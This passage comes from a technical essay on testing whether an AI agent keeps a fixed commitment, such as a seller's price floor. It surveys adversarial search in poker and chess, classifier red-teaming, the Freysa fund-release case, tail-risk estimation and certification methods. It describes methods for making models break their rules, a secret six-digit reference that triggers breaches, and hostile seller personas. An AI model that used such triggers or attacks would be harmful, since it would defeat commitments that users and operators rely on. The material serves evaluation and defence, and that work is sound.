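To estimate the worst case, Lisý and Bowling wrote an opponent that can consult the tested program's strategy. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each action by the program, it looks up how likely that action would have been with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then makes the bet with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody will bet again.

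This crude opponent looks only one action ahead, but it plays legal poker, so the best possible opponent must win at least as much on average. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's worst-case loss, apart from sampling error.

| Program | Largest measured loss, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
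| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

After allowing for sampling error, every program lost more than 3,180 to the searching opponent. This is over four times the loss from folding every hand and more than 130 times the largest margin between the leading programs in the competition. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match but lost more than Act1 did to the searching opponent, so the ordinary results didn't predict which of the two would lose more.

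The result also depended on which bets the opponent could make. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that used exact information about the cards but had planned for only a few bet sizes. The program looked safe when they restricted their opponent to those sizes. The opponent lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent with the same restriction would have won 90. With 56 options, which let it reach more situations, their opponent won 2,403 thousandths, or about 2.4 big blinds per hand.

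Poker losses vary in size, and no program broke a stated rule. The closest parallel in the seller's case is a buyer who runs the published policy to see how it would respond.

### Forcing a chess model to break the rules

A chess experiment comes closer to a commitment, because it tests whether a model ever breaks a fixed rule. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on records of chess games. The models never saw a board or a list of the rules. Each model had to produce the next move from the moves so far, and the researchers tested whether that move was always legal.

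In 10,000 unseen games, between 99.75% and 99.98% of the moves made by models trained on the largest datasets were legal. The researchers then tested whether an opponent could lead these models to make an illegal move.

Their most successful opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. Before each move, it finds the model's most likely illegal reply to each of its legal options, then plays the option for which that reply is most probable. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone has if the network is published. A game takes about half a minute or less on one modern graphics processor.

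The following results are for models trained in the usual way, to predict the next symbol in the game record:

| Training games | Start of the test game | Games broken by a random opponent | Games broken by the searching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | 10 moves from a training game | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 10 moves from a training game | 11% | just under 40% |
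| 16 million human games | 60 random legal moves | 50% | 86% |

In the ordinary test, about 99.85% of each model's moves were legal. The table counts whole games instead of moves, so some of the difference arises because each game gives the model many chances to err. The random opponent is a fairer comparison. It broke the first model in 67% of games without searching, so the search accounts for only part of the 97%.

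The model trained on human games looked much safer until the game began from an unfamiliar position. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had learned to stay close to sensible human play, where it rarely met a position that exposed its poor grasp of the rules. An opponent who controls the opening as well as the later moves can lead it into unfamiliar positions.

One hostile opponent tried to disrupt the board position that a decoder could read from the model's internal activity. It broke the first model in only 54% of games, fewer than the random opponent did. A tester who had tried only this attack would have badly underestimated the danger.

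Some rule violations were false announcements that the game was over. For the first model, in a breakdown of the searching opponent's successes, illegal moves account for about 45% of games and false announcements for 50%. The 45% figure is the relevant one for readers who care only about illegal moves.

The experiment closely matches the price floor in that the rule is exact, a program can check it, and the opponent uses only legal moves. The models are much less similar to a commercial negotiating agent, because they have only 86 million parameters and learned only chess.

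### Finding failures in text by hand

An older experiment with text showed that people can search effectively for failures without an automated opponent. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a program that continues a story without injuring any characters. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury.

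The researchers drew about 100,000 random examples, each a story with a proposed next sentence. Human labellers marked 2,447 of these as injurious, and the first classifier missed two of them. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, which left roughly 72,700 accepted sentences. About 0.003% of the accepted sentences were therefore injurious, or one in 36,000, with a 95% upper limit of about one in 11,500.

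At ten seconds per sentence, a person reading random filtered text would need about 100 hours to reach a failure. When Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to write examples that would fool the classifier, it took them an average of 20 minutes. A tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements reduced this to 13 minutes.

The researchers then trained the classifier on thousands of successful attacks. The new version took 44 minutes to fool by hand and 26 minutes with the tool. It missed two injurious examples in the random test, the same number as before, so no one could have told from that test alone that it had become harder to attack.

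The two measurements cover slightly different tasks. The contractors could write both the story and the next sentence, while a real user would control only the story. The generator might never produce some of the sentences that fooled the classifier. The filter settings may also have differed. While collecting attacks for training, the researchers counted an injurious text as a success if its injury score was below 5%, but the filter in the random test rejected anything above about 0.2%. The 20 minutes therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how long a user would need to break the complete system.

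The models are also old and small by 2026 standards. The experiment still illustrates how weakly the results of the random test and the search were related, because one stayed the same while the other doubled.

### An agent with money to lose

Freysa was an AI agent with public code and control of a pot of money, and its one rule was never to release the funds. In November 2024, 195 people sent it a total of 482 messages, and one of those messages led it to release about $47,000.

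The Freysa case has nearly all the features of the seller's problem. Freysa was supposed to refuse, outsiders could write whatever they liked, and whoever found an exception would keep the gain. Unlike the game-playing programs, Freysa lost real money.

One violation in 482 messages is 0.2%, but that figure doesn't estimate the violation rate on any stated test distribution, because the messages weren't a random sample from one. The senders were trying to get the money, and the rate could have been far lower among people with ordinary questions. The messages also weren't independent, since each person sent about two and a half on average and could change approach after a refusal. The count ended with the success, so 482 is the length of the search rather than a sample size that a tester had fixed in advance.

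After the first 481 messages, all without a failure, the usual i.i.d. calculation would have given a misleading 95% upper limit of 0.62% on the failure rate, and the next message emptied the pot.

Freysa shows that a long run of failed attacks can end in a complete loss, with no gradual rise in small violations to warn the owner. It is a single case that people remember because somebody won, so it doesn't indicate what share of agents with similar rules would give their money away.

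### A negotiator that coped with hostile sellers

Some policies still perform well when the other side becomes unpleasant. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to buy products within a private budget. The model's commitment is that it should never offer more than this budget, which is the buyer's equivalent of the seller's floor.

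For a completed deal, the buyer's reward during training was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the budget, P the final price and C the seller's cost. If a profitable deal was possible, buying at the seller's cost earned 1 and paying the full budget earned 0. Walking away also earned 0. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1, so the training punished violations directly.

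The researchers tested the agent on 128 products that it had not seen in training. Another language model played the seller, first with neutral instructions and then with one of three added paragraphs. These told it to beg for a better price, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model without this training:

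| Seller | Trained buyer's average reward | Trained buyer: offers above budget | Llama 3.3 70B: offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.10% | 15.6% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.20% | 10.2% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.20% | 36.9% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 1.17% | 52.0% |

The percentages are shares of negotiations. The trained buyer earned a positive average reward from every seller, while many untrained models lost money on average against the insulting and unyielding ones. The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The paper's main table and appendix give different rewards for GPT-5.4 against two of the hostile sellers, but the trained buyer is far ahead in both. This is good evidence that training can make an agent less vulnerable to social pressure.

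A positive reward doesn't mean the buyer kept its commitment, however, because a few breaches hardly affect an average over hundreds of negotiations. The trained buyer went over budget about twelve times as often against the unyielding seller as against the neutral one. The 1.17% is six breaches in 512 negotiations.

GPT-5.4 with high reasoning earned less than the trained buyer but never exceeded its budget against any of the four sellers. That is the better result for someone who cares mainly about the budget, though the sample is small. The margins of error imply that GPT-5.4 faced the unyielding seller in about 256 negotiations. Zero overruns in that many negotiations puts an upper limit of 1.2% on the overrun rate, so the true rate could still be as high as the trained buyer's.

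Liu and colleagues wrote one paragraph of instructions for each of the three hostile sellers and used it for every product and buyer. The sellers responded to the conversation, but nobody searched for more effective instructions by revising them after seeing which messages brought a buyer closest to its limit. Each persona is therefore another fixed test distribution, like the hardball opponent in TERMS-Bench.

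A search would use the results of one round to design the next. The tester might keep the sentences that came before a breach, vary them and try again, possibly thousands of times. Picking the worst of the three personas is a very small search, but it raises the breach rate from 0.10% to 1.17%, and a seller who wanted a breach would have reason to try more.

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) goes a step further by keeping the evaluated strategy fixed while an attacker revises its counter-strategy each round. The researchers recorded the strategy's payoff in every round, including the worst. Strategies from their own method held up better than those from rival methods, which is more informative than a good result against a fixed list of personalities. But the payoffs are still averages over several scenarios, and the worst-round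 result, like the poker opponent's winnings, shows only how much harm this attacker managed to do.

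## Searching for violations, and what an unsuccessful search shows

A seller can run the same kind of search as these opponents before any buyer does. Most negotiations in a sampled test are ordinary ones in which nothing goes wrong, while a search concentrates on those most likely to end in a violation. A single confirmed violation refutes the commitment, and the seller can then repair the policy or withdraw the claim. A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret.

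### Running a search

The tester first defines the reachable set R by writing down everything a buyer can control. For the seller's agent, this might be any text up to the length limit, in any language, over any number of messages, for any product, with as many fresh starts as the buyer likes. If the list leaves out something buyers can do, such as opening several accounts, the search will look more thorough than it is, because it hasn't covered all of R.

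Next, the tester scores candidate situations by their predicted chance of a violation and runs the policy on those with the highest scores. One such score is the probability that the agent accepts less than $100. The tester can change a few words in a situation, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat. This fails against policy B because the score is zero until all six digits of the customer reference are right, so a wrong guess doesn't help the tester make a better one.

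The last step is to confirm and record each violation. Suppose every situation has a 1% chance of a violation and the tester tries 10,000 of them once each. About 100 will produce a violation, although none is more likely to do so than the rest. Fresh runs help distinguish these chance results from situations where violations are likely. If a situation produces a violation in 20 fresh runs out of 20, the 95% lower limit on its violation probability is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. This is also a lower limit on the worst-case violation probability w. The first run doesn't count towards the 20, because it was the reason for picking the situation. The record should include the exact input, the policy version and the sampling settings, so that someone else can repeat the result.

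### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A good agent fails so rarely that a tester has few examples of dangerous situations to learn from. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from worse agents. In one experiment, agents controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, and training had taken about 300,000. Random testing for as many episodes as training would therefore have produced about three falls.

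Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and the training records included those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict a fall from the starting pose and the stage of training. They then drew a batch of poses from the test distribution, ran the finished agent only on the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and any collision with a wall was a failure.

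| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

These are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which replayed the poses that had caused falls in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It found nothing for one agent, because an agent can learn to handle the cases it met in training and still fail elsewhere.

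The search used only starting conditions that the test distribution could produce, so a long enough random test would also have found the failures it exposed. But it didn't test any conditions outside that distribution, and a buyer may choose those.

The method also works only if weak and strong agents fail in related ways. A seller could collect breaches from early training versions, or from the same network with shorter instructions, and train a predictor on the transcripts. The predictor might learn that claims of an earlier written agreement are risky. It would learn nothing about policy B's reference unless the weaker versions also reacted to it.

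Directed testing can also distinguish between agents that random testing can't. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never failed in the random tests, so those tests could not rank the 36. Selecting a version using directed tests gave one that was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random tests.

### Recovering the average rate from a directed search

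A directed search finds far more violations than ordinary use would produce, so the raw share of violations is no estimate of the violation rate p. Importance weighting corrects for this. If the tester draws situations from a distribution Q instead of the test distribution D, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ [D(s) / Q(s)] · c(s),

where the sum runs over the n tested situations and c(s) is 1 if the run produced a violation and 0 otherwise. A situation that Q makes fifty times likelier than D counts for one fiftieth.

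The policy in this example breaches its floor in one of every 100 negotiations with buyers who claim an earlier agreement, and never otherwise. Such buyers make up 1% of D, so p is 0.01%. If the tester raises their share to half, 10,000 negotiations include about 5,000 of them and produce about 50 breaches. Each breach has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 1/50. Fifty breaches have a weighted total of 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.01%, the correct rate. Random testing would need about 500,000 negotiations to produce 50 breaches.

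In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, this method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. Uesato and colleagues also prove that the most efficient Q is proportional to D(s) times the square root of the violation probability v(s).

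The estimate is correct on average if Q can produce every situation that contributes to p, but a poor choice of Q can still make almost every individual estimate wrong. Suppose the seller's policy also always sells below the floor to buyers who ask to pay in a foreign currency, who make up 0.01% of D. The true rate is now 0.02%. If the tester's predictor rates these buyers as safe, they may make up only one in a million of the directed negotiations. In that case, 99% of tests of 10,000 negotiations include none of these buyers and give an estimate of about 0.01%, half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, one such buyer appears with a weight of 100, which raises the estimate to about 1%.

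Drawing half of the situations from D itself limits the damage, because no weight can then exceed 2. About 61% of such tests would still miss the second fault, the same proportion as for random tests of 5,000 negotiations.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't bound the worst case. Suppose the tester has discovered policy B's reference and quotes it in half of 10,000 negotiations. The policy breaches its floor 5,000 times. Each breach has a weight of 1/500,000, so the estimated violation rate is exactly one in a million. This is correct for ordinary customers, but a buyer who knows the reference gets a breach every time. The seller should therefore report both the weighted rate for ordinary use and the highest unweighted v(s) that the search confirmed, which is a lower bound on w.

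#### Rare replies to a single message

Importance weighting also helps to measure v(s) when a model answers partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that checking only one reply per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful reply.

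Drawing 10,000 replies to every message takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered copy, and weighted each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and the copy. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights, which a buyer has if the seller publishes them. It also uses another model to judge which replies are harmful, and that model can make mistakes.

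They then had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A precise measurement of v(s) for one message is therefore weak evidence about v(s) for similar messages. Rewording every promising message 25 times would add little compute to the seller's search.

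### Forecasting the worst of many samples

To forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, Jones and colleagues convert each sampled query's v(s) to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln v(s)),

which rises with v(s). If S(ψ) is the share of situations that score above ψ, the forecast assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b.

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores. The worst of n situations should score near −(ln n + b)/a, the level that one situation in n exceeds. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values of many kinds of random quantity tend towards the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

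Suppose one negotiation in 100 has a violation probability v of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a v of at least one in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln v falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the trend is a straight line, every further tenfold increase in n divides −ln v by 1.5 again. The tester can then forecast, without having seen a violation, that the worst situation will have a violation probability of 0.2% among 10,000 negotiations, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

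Forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap language model that could write many attacks and a more expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

The forecast relies on use resembling the test and on adversaries not adapting, but it can fail even when both conditions hold. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

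The forecast can fail because the scores may not follow a straight line as far out as it extends, or because the sample may lack a rare kind of input that has the highest scores. In a constructed example of the second problem, a model had to keep a password secret, and only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against the model. If the prompts are independent draws, a sample of 44 contains no such attack about 87% of the time, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one such attack about 94% of the time.

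When the sample came only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment prompts came from the other families, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A buyer who picks the message makes the test and deployment distributions differ by much more than that.

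Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the line through a small sample's highest scores would predict the highest scores in a larger set. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords in the password game, and by a factor of 14 in a navigation game. It also lowered the worst-case risk. But they tested only the kinds of tasks they had used in training, so the result gives the seller little assurance against a buyer who invents a new kind of message.

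### Estimating outputs too rare to find

Some violations may be too rare to find by either sampling or search. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that a small language model would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on a random input. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

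"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model will produce a particular word. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the word, then weights the results to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the numbers inside the network, and uses their distribution to estimate how often they would be extreme enough to produce the word. Importance sampling gave better results in the paper's experiments, but it works only if the search finds such inputs.

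Wu and Hilton use the hash function SHA-256 to show that an event's probability can be easy to estimate even when nobody can feasibly find an input that causes it. Finding an input with a given 256-bit fingerprint is infeasible, but the chance that a random input has it is about 2^−256. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives a similar example for an AI system that causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, the estimated probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, and nobody has to find an input that activates all 20. This estimate assumes that the features are independent. If one phrase in the input switches on all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1%.

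Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had already run the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs and counted how often each word appeared, so every target word was known to be a possible output. Real safety tests lack this check. For the rarest words, the input searches often found no input that produced the word and gave an estimate of zero, which in these cases showed only that the method had failed.

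The activation-based method avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. A tester can estimate a probability of one in a million in six steps of one in ten, at each step keeping the tenth of the samples that come closest to the event and making varied copies of them. They applied this to the numbers inside the network instead of to text. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered. Parulekar and Liu point out that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and that someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer estimates that are too high.

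The models in these experiments had at most four layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) goes further and estimates a network's average output without running it on any samples, but only for simple networks with random, untrained weights. A commercial negotiating agent is a much harder case. All these methods also estimate a rate under a stated distribution. A positive estimate gives the seller a reason to keep searching, but it doesn't measure how easily a buyer could find the violation.

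### Reading an empty search

An unsuccessful search shows that the policy kept its commitment in every run the tester made. It can also bound the probability of finding a violation, but only for further searches of the same kind. The Alignment Research Center suggests thinking of a red team, a group hired to attack a system, as a process that produces inputs and has some chance of success. Suppose the seller hires 300 testers who work independently for an hour each, and none gets a price below $100. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such testers would succeed within an hour.

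That bound covers another tester from the same pool who has an hour, but not a buyer with ten hours, a better attack program or a friend who has already found a violation. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may search with more resources than the developers did. Even if the bound holds, a thousand buyers who each try for an hour could include ten who succeed, and one of them could publish the message that worked.

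The sample size here is the number of independent searches, so a program that tries a million messages, each a variation on the last, counts as one search.

Software engineers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey, in which the species already seen help estimate how many remain undiscovered. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the statistics are simple when a fuzzer generates its inputs independently. Most modern fuzzers learn from earlier results, which breaks the i.i.d. assumption, so the estimates need correcting. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs after such adaptive searches.

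A long quiet period is also weak evidence that nothing remains. Suppose the Nth fault takes 2^N seconds to find, counted from the start of the search. The nineteenth appears after six days and the twentieth after twelve. A tester who fixed the first nineteen and reported only on the next five days would report no faults. The twelve days after the twentieth would also turn up nothing. If buyers together searched a thousand times as long as the tester, they would find about ten more faults. Real faults may not follow this pattern, but the tester couldn't tell from the quiet period whether they did.

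#### When a search can be complete

If R is small enough, the tester can try all of it. Suppose buyers can only fill in a form with three fields, each with 100 options. There are a million ways to fill it in, and a thousand copies running ten-minute negotiations could cover them in a week. If the policy always does the same thing in the same situation, finding no violations would prove that w is zero for that form.

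This approach soon becomes impossible as the buyer's freedom grows. If a situation consists of 20 numbers between 0 and 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has at least 10^20 points. At a billion tests per second, covering it would take more than 3,000 years. The policy could still commit a violation between grid points, so the tester would also need to prove that the policy's behaviour can't change over such short distances. Free text allows far more situations than this grid has points.

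#### Testing the search itself

A tester can estimate how much a search is likely to miss by running it on policies with planted faults. The seller could train 20 copies of the agent, each with a different hidden weakness, and give them to testers without saying what the weaknesses are. If the testers find 18 of the 20, a search that finds nothing in the real policy is decent evidence against faults of those kinds, but it is hardly any evidence if they find only two. How well the result applies to the real policy depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. No such trial can rule out a cryptographic trigger of the kind described earlier, because no feasible search would find it.

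### What a report of a search must state

A statement such as "our experts could not make the agent break its floor" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to judge it. The report should cover at least five matters:

| Matter | What the seller might write | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers had the network's weights and could read its probabilities | A buyer with more access than the testers may succeed where they failed |
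| Budget | 300 people for an hour each, and 5,000 hours of computing | The reader can compare it with what a buyer would spend to save $500,000 |
| Reachable set | Any text in English or Spanish, up to 50 messages, one account | Other languages and multiple accounts remain untested |
| Methods | Manual attempts, automated rewording, and a risk predictor trained on weaker versions | Each method has its own blind spots |
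| Near misses | The highest confirmed chance of accepting less than $100 was 0.4% | It shows how close the policy came to a clear failure |

In this example, the near miss is a small probability of violation. An agent that accepts $99 in 0.4% of runs has broken a commitment never to accept that price, and a buyer who can restart the negotiation has an even chance of at least one breach within 173 attempts. If the commitment allows no exceptions, the seller has to report the near miss as a violation.

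The report should also list the violations that testers found and the seller repaired. After the repairs, testers have to start the search again on the final version, since even the repaired Go programs lost to newly trained opponents.

Near misses are most informative when the report shows how they changed during the search. Suppose searches of two policies both end without a sale below $100. In the first, the highest acceptance probability stayed near one in a billion throughout. In the second, it rose from one in a million to one in 1,000 and was still rising when the money ran out. A longer search would probably find a violation in the second policy. The first policy may be sound, or it may be policy B, which produces no near misses.

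## Changing the terms so that a guarantee holds for chosen situations

A seller who can't bound the worst-case violation probability w by testing may be able to make a bound possible by controlling which situations reach the policy or which of the policy's actions take effect. The first remedy below removes the buyer's choice of situation, and the last ones let the buyer write anything.

### Drawing the situation at random

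The test's 0.03% limit holds if later situations come from the test distribution D, and the seller can arrange this. The seller first fixes the policy by publishing its fingerprint. A lottery then draws the whole situation from D, including the product, the opening offer and the script of messages, and the buyer decides only whether to take part. Each draw leads to a violation with probability p, however much the buyer knows about the violating set. The expected loss is again at most $150 per draw, and replay fails because nobody can request the situation that worked last time.

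The draw has to come after the seller fixes the policy, since a seller who knew the drawn situations could train a policy to behave well only in those. Neither side should run the lottery alone. Each can pick a long secret number, publish a cryptographic hash of it, and reveal the number once both hashes are public. The sum of the two numbers selects the situation, and it is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Whoever reveals last learns the result first and may refuse to continue, so a side that refuses should lose a deposit.

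A buyer who can walk away after a draw and has a copy of the policy can also run it on the drawn situation and go ahead only if the price comes out below $100. The limit still holds for each draw, but every completed sale could be a breach. At the test's upper limit, such a buyer needs about 3,300 draws to find one price below $100, so the seller has to charge for draws or ration them.

The main cost is that the buyer can no longer say anything, and any free text brings the choice back. Suppose the lottery draws a part a of the situation and the buyer adds a message m. The violation probability becomes

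Σ D(a) · max v(a, m), over all messages m.

Even if the lottery assigns every buyer a random reference, a buyer facing policy B can get the $50 price by typing 482913 in a comments box, if the network also reads that box. The maximum is then 1 for every a, and the sum is also 1. A delivery address or the name of an attached file would also work if the network reads it.

### A menu small enough to test in full

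The seller can let the buyer choose from a limited set of situations and test all of them. Suppose an offer consists of one of 1,000 prices and one of 20 delivery terms, and the negotiation is always in one of 10 states, such as "first offer" or "final offer". That makes 1,000 × 20 × 10 = 200,000 situations. If each decision takes a second, one copy of the policy takes 2.3 days to cover them all, and a thousand copies running in parallel take just over three minutes.

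If the policy is deterministic and none of its 200,000 answers breaks the commitment, w is exactly zero, as with the three-field form that a search could cover completely. This result holds without a confidence level.

This works only if the 10 states contain everything the network retains. If the network's input instead includes the last three offers in full, there are 20,000³, or eight trillion, situations, and a thousand copies would need about 250 years to test them. Adding the six-digit customer reference to the original menu gives 200 billion situations, which would take the same thousand copies more than six years. The seller can avoid that by leaving the reference out of the network's input, which also removes policy B's fault.

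Free text allows far too many possible inputs to check them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker who can only run the model must try all of them in the worst case. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token messages.

A policy that acts partly at random needs many runs in each situation. To show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.1% in all 200,000 situations at once, the tester needs about 15,200 runs without a violation in each, by the same reasoning as for testing by category. The total is three billion runs, which would take a thousand copies 35 days, and the guaranteed limit is 0.1% instead of zero.

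It is simpler to run the policy once in every situation, save the answers and use the saved table from then on. The table gives the same answers on any computer, and anyone can use a spreadsheet to check it for prices below $100.

The seller can still let a language model chat with the buyer and translate the result into a menu item, provided that only the item reaches the policy. A buyer may trick the model into passing on the wrong item, but the policy's answer to that item also meets the floor. The binding reply must come from a menu too, or the model could promise a discount of its own. The seller still loses deals that aren't on the menu, such as a split delivery that would have suited both sides.

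### Refusing what falls outside the tested region

Buyers will ask for things the menu doesn't cover. The seller can answer all such requests with one fixed action, such as quoting the list price or passing the buyer to a person. If that action keeps the commitment, w stays at zero.

The right fixed action depends on the commitment. Refusing to sell always satisfies a price floor, but refusing to decide can break a promise to refund every faulty order. The safe action under that promise is to pay the refund, but customers whose orders are fine will then learn to send unusual requests to get one.

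Unlike a menu, the region where a learned policy is reliable usually has no sharp boundary. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for a learner that decides for itself when to abstain. The learner receives n examples drawn from a distribution P and correctly labelled by a yes-or-no rule, then settles on a classifier h. An adversary who knows h, the true rule and the learner's method then supplies any n inputs. The learner sees the whole batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

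To decide which inputs to refuse, the algorithm searches for a second classifier of the same type as h that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch. It refuses the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest until no such classifier exists. When the search stops, h is wrong on accepted inputs that make up at most a share ε of the batch. If h were wrong on more, the true rule would be another such classifier, because it is of the same type and agrees with h on the training examples, and the search would have continued.

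With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner errs on at most a share ε of the batch, whatever the adversary supplies. It also refuses at most a share ε of fresh inputs from P. Here

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appeared in the backdoor defence. For a very simple class with d = 10 and δ = 5%, ε is 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million. Matching the seller's 0.03% would take about 7.5 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, any learner needs a number of examples that grows with d/ε².

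The method defends well against replay. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the adversary filled the batch with copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. A version of the algorithm stayed accurate and refused mostly the adversary's inputs, because a second classifier can disagree with the first on many inputs at once when they are identical and lie in a doubtful region.

The guarantee doesn't protect a seller from a single expensive mistake, since one breach in a large batch fits easily within ε. The learner must also see the batch before it answers. The follow-up paper *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the earlier work proved such unlabelled examples necessary, so an agent that has to reply to each buyer immediately can't have this guarantee. A seller could treat the day's deals as provisional and confirm or refuse them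 overnight. But the theorem also assumes that the right rule belongs to a known class of limited flexibility, and nobody has such a class for open-ended negotiation.

### Sampling after the buyer has chosen

In randomised smoothing, the agent makes its random draws after the buyer has chosen the situation. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of its input, runs the policy on each copy and goes with the majority answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far somebody would have to move the input to change that answer.

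Suppose a policy makes a yes-or-no decision on an input made of numbers, and we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number. Let M be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. If someone moves the input a distance r, the worst possible policy for a given M gives the minority answer everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. That region is a half-space, which is also the extreme case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

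Only the noise along the direction of the move now matters, and it is an ordinary normal variable. The boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(M) from the original input, because a share M of the noisy copies falls short of it. After the move, that distance has shrunk by r, so the original answer has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(M) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(M),

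which is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and M = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(M) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A move of 1.0 could reduce the majority from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 could reduce it to an even split.

The agent doesn't know M and has to estimate it from samples. The test distribution is the noise around the input the agent received, and the agent draws that noise itself after the buyer has committed to the input, so the samples are i.i.d. from the right distribution. This holds even if the buyer knows everything about the policy, because the buyer controls only where the noise is centred.

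In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the majority answer and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on M, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. If all 100,000 agree, the clean-test formula gives a limit of 0.001^(1/100,000), and the radius is 3.8σ. A buyer who sends 1,000 inputs could obtain about one wrong certificate at that error level. Reducing the error level to one in a million lowers the best radius only to 3.6σ.

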